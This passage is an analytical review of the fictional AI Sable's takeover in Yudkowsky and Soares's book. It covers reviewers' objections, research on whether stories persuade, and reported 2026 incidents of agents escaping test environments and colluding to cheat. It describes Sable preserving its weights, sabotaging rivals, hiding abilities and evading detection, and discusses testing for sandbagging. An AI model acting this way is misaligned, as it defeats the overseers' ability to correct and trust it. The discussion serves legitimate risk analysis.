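The story doesn't settle what counts as survival for Sable. One reviewer noticed that Sable identifies with its weights, the numbers that training produced, and that its copies work together to preserve them. People don't feel that way about their DNA. Few would agree to die if a clone could replace them, and identical twins don't automatically cooperate. In the book, Sable's chips share memories on the first night, so it makes sense to treat them as one mind. That is harder to do once Galvanic has sent copies out to customers. It is also harder in the video, where the copies are separate from the start, a change that made Sable more like current AI.

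The same reviewer thinks that an AI this attached to its weights might attack too early. Its makers could retrain it at any time, so it might have to act while its chances were poor, and people would then get a warning. Sable doesn't face this choice, the reviewer says, because the story starts when it is already strong enough to win. One commenter replied that an AI has better reason to be patient than a person does, since it can often expect to grow stronger. Another objected that its successors will grow stronger too, and may not share its goals. Sable's sabotage of rival projects is a sensible response to that danger, but a risky one to keep up for three years without being caught.

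The book moved one reader from thinking extinction by AI was far-fetched to being unsure. The reader found it pleasant to read but wanted fewer parables and more facts, and couldn't think of anyone to recommend it to.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found the Sable story engaging but thought the AI overcame its obstacles too easily. He thinks each obstacle suggests something people could do better. Companies could take warning signs more seriously and guard their models more closely, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read what more powerful AIs write. He also doubts that an AI could invent microscopic self-replicating factories as readily as the book suggests, particularly if it were only moderately superhuman.

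The doubt about the factories is reasonable, but it concerns a stage of the plot when people already depend on Sable, which is too late to save anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also avoid a common weakness in takeover stories, in which an AI kills everybody at once and loses the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Sable keeps most people alive and working while it builds up its robots, so it can wait if the factories take five years longer than planned. The difficulty of building things therefore matters mainly because it gives people more time to find out what is going on and other AIs more time to catch up.

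Kraus objects that the rest of the world hardly changes while Sable develops. Its makers do no real safety testing on an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic for the world of 2025, and much more so for a world with AIs as capable as Sable. He expects job losses, scams and other visible harm would have alarmed the public much earlier.

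The authors answer online that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that a claim so sweeping would need a book of its own. The authors could also point out that their argument doesn't need everyone to be oblivious, because people can suspect an AI and still fail to agree on what to do. But then the story should show people suspecting Sable. Sable never faces a public investigation, and the story would be more convincing if it faced one and survived.

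### What the reviewers disagree about

Shlegeris and Collier both find the sudden jump hard to believe, but Shlegeris calls the story solid, while Collier thinks the whole book has the same weakness. They expect different things from the story. Shlegeris treats it as an example of how AI could take over, so he can replace the implausible step with a more plausible one. He thinks things would probably still have gone badly if Galvanic had added machines gradually.

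Collier answers that "details matter" because different takeover stories call for different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. She argues that this proposal follows from specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. If several AIs improved gradually, it might make more sense to study them and use some to watch others.

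Harms agrees with Collier that details matter but thinks she has this one wrong. He quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment to act together. In another passage he quotes, government officials choose caution, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless people run it. Yudkowsky and Soares had clearly thought about both possibilities. But neither passage is long enough to show why the AIs would cooperate with each other or why nobody could stop the people with the stolen copy, and Collier's policies depend on the answers.

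A weak detail matters little if the story only has to show that a takeover is possible, but much more if it has to make the book's near-certainty believable, because every plot change that gives people another chance to notice or resist makes the ending less certain.

The reviewers also disagree about who the book is for. Shlegeris doesn't know of anything half as good for newcomers, though he thinks it ignores most of the objections that better-informed readers would raise. Collier sends newcomers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts because she thinks the full argument is there. Readers who know the debate can supply a missing step in the Sable story or decide that it doesn't matter, but newcomers can't easily tell which steps the authors have defended elsewhere and which they chose because they were easier to write. Most of these reviewers already knew the debate well. Shlegeris says he isn't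 good at predicting how lay readers will respond, and Collier says she "can't begin to guess" whether the book will convince them.

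## What is known about whether such a story persuades

The book has reached a lot of people. MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising appeal that it got to number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that the authors' interviews and appearances had drawn millions of views. Its endorsers include Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) report in *One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. By June 2026 the book was on sale in seven other languages, with German and Mandarin editions on the way (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

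These figures are weak evidence of persuasion. A bestseller list counts sales, and people often buy books they expect to agree with. Someone who watched an interview with Soares may never have heard of Sable. MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently. It said members of Congress had told its staff that the book affected their thinking, but people tend to be polite to an author's colleagues. MIRI also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work, so it probably didn't have good measurements already. 80,000 Hours asks viewers of its Sable video what worked and what confused them, but publishes no answers alongside the video.

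Individual readers reacted differently. A blogger called cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, had many qualms after 49 pages and then reported a change of mind. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum was "distinctly underwhelmed", according to *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. Neither remark shows how much the Sable chapters contributed to the reaction.

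### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk on the book at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys of the audience's opinions taken before and after it. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

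In the survey, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one, and the other 54 gave the same answer.

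Newcomers changed their estimates most often. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are small, and the two experts' changes could easily be chance. Still, it makes sense that people who already know an argument would learn less from hearing it again.

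Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their answers, and took this as further evidence that the audience had updated its beliefs. But someone swept along by a good speaker would probably feel more confident too, so the increase isn't strong evidence of that.

The survey had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, and also that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. A bigger problem for judging Sable is that Soares's talk summarised the case for the danger, so the survey did not measure the story's separate effect. To measure what the story adds, researchers would have to give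 one group of readers the whole book and another group the book without Part II.

### Research on other stories

Psychologists have studied the effect of other stories more carefully. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. They then asked the readers how absorbed they had been in the story ("narrative transportation") and what they believed about related matters, such as how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story suggested and noticed fewer false notes in it.

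Absorption in a story seems to cause at least part of the story's effect on readers' beliefs. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock gave some of the 258 participants a reading task that made it harder to become absorbed, and those readers ended up with beliefs less like the story's. So the effect doesn't seem to arise only because people get more absorbed in stories they already agree with.

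They also told some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction. This generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards. That is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who rely on telling readers that the details of the Sable story aren't a prediction. If their readers respond as the readers of the mall killing story did, some will believe the details anyway. In the Coda, Yudkowsky and Soares also explain which part of the story to believe and why, which might work better than a label alone. But readers reach the Coda only after three chapters about Sable.

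The experiments may also explain part of the split among reviewers. A reader who is repeatedly distracted by the prose, as Shakeel Hashim was, is less absorbed and would probably notice more of the plot's weak points. But the story about the mall is much easier to picture than an AI thinking in strings of numbers, so the result may not apply to the Sable story.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of many such studies in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016). Across 37 studies with 7,376 people, the correlation between seeing a story and holding the beliefs it favours was 0.17. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure came from only five studies.

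A correlation of 0.17 is small. If you picked one person who had seen a story and one who hadn't, the first would hold the belief closer to the story's view roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if stories had no effect. An effect of that size could matter across a large readership, but it is much smaller than the change Yudkowsky and Soares want, since they hope readers will become nearly certain of a disaster and support an international ban. Braddock and Dillard also compared stories with no story, so we can't tell from their result whether three more chapters of argument would have persuaded readers as much.

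### Warnings about AI

Critics of books like this one often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. Over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit.

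The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from today's problems. People still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's summary, which gives bias, misinformation and job loss as examples of present harms.

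So even a headline can raise concern about an AI catastrophe, at least for the length of a survey. The Sable story's three chapters could have a larger effect, because they give readers time to imagine how a catastrophe would happen, or a smaller one, because they give sceptics many more details to reject. The experiments give no reason to think that readers of the story will stop caring about ordinary fraud or lost jobs.

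*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results. The researchers, who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people to learn which would get the public to demand regulation. Messages about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. This needn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, since a message can make people more worried about extinction and still do less to get them to act than a message about their children.

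Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a message as stark as the book's title makes people defensive, because people avoid reminders of their own death. They infer this from general research on such reminders. They also argue that people find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, such as being taken apart by tiny machines or AIs building incomprehensible megaprojects. These examples closely resemble the last chapter of the Sable story. By the same reasoning, the middle of the story should be more persuasive, because there Sable defrauds people, befriends the lonely and replaces workers with robots.

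They count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the successes in mobilising the public. This is an awkward case for them because the film was fiction about mass death. They say it worked because its audience already had something to compare it with. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that's right, a story about an AI takeover should become more persuasive once something a little like it has happened.

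### The story after a year of news

Events a little like the Sable story happened in 2026. AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments, and by July agents were breaking into other companies' systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe large groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Three outside researchers spent six days investigating one of the attacks and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. It quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's comment that people would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose" and the humans in it as too blind and stupid. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected real events to be harder to believe than their story.

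The incidents make parts of the Sable story easier to believe. Copies of an AI cooperated in ways their makers hadn't approved. The company was slow to tell the public, and according to the anniversary post, the incident turned out in August to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

But people found out within months and reacted. MIRI writes that a global conversation about AI has begun, and links it to the incidents, a resignation from Anthropic, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees. This is closer to what Jakub Kraus expected than to the Sable story, in which nobody suspects an AI for years. A defender of the story could reply that Sable would have hidden better because it is more capable than these agents. That may be true, but we can't judge from agents that people caught how well a more capable one would hide.

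News of the "swarm" of agents made AI risk feel real "for the first time" to the underwhelmed reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to the title of the post. The book hadn't done that, and neither had Yudkowsky's arguments, which the reader had found intellectually convincing in 2022 but still hadn't done much about. This is only one person's account, but it fits the explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues gave for *The Day After*. It also means that researchers surveying the book's readers today would have trouble separating the effect of Sable from that of the news.

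### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Sable could prove but chooses not to, allows a closer comparison. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

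The book had been out for fourteen months. Yudkowsky and Soares had used this ability to show how extraordinary Sable was, and readers could reasonably have thought the ability was far off. Readers can no longer dismiss the story for that reason. The authors don't deserve much credit for the timing, though, because they chose the near-future date for convenience.

The ability also arrived differently. Sable gains it overnight, without Galvanic knowing what its new model can do. Alpöge guided the work himself until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). There had been many signs that AI was getting this good. By March, according to the anniversary post, Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. By June, MIRI was sending readers a memo on an OpenAI model's solution to a well-known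 problem associated with mathematician Paul Erdős. One of the story's critics had argued that slightly weaker AIs would already be doing impressive work before one could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and this is what happened.

The proof is almost no evidence about whether an AI would hide such an ability, because if Claude had hidden it, there would have been no proof to report. Publication also doesn't show that Claude reveals everything it can do, since an AI might reveal one result and hold back another. Researchers would have to test for this directly, for instance by checking whether a model does worse on a task when given evidence that success will lead to closer supervision.

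The proof doesn't show that an AI would seek power either. To take over, Sable also has to have a goal its makers didn't intend, run where nobody is watching, and avoid being identified for three years. A model could be better at mathematics than anyone alive and do none of those things. It is also too soon to treat the absence of a takeover as evidence against the story, because Sable still looked like a good product to its customers a few weeks after its own night of mathematics.
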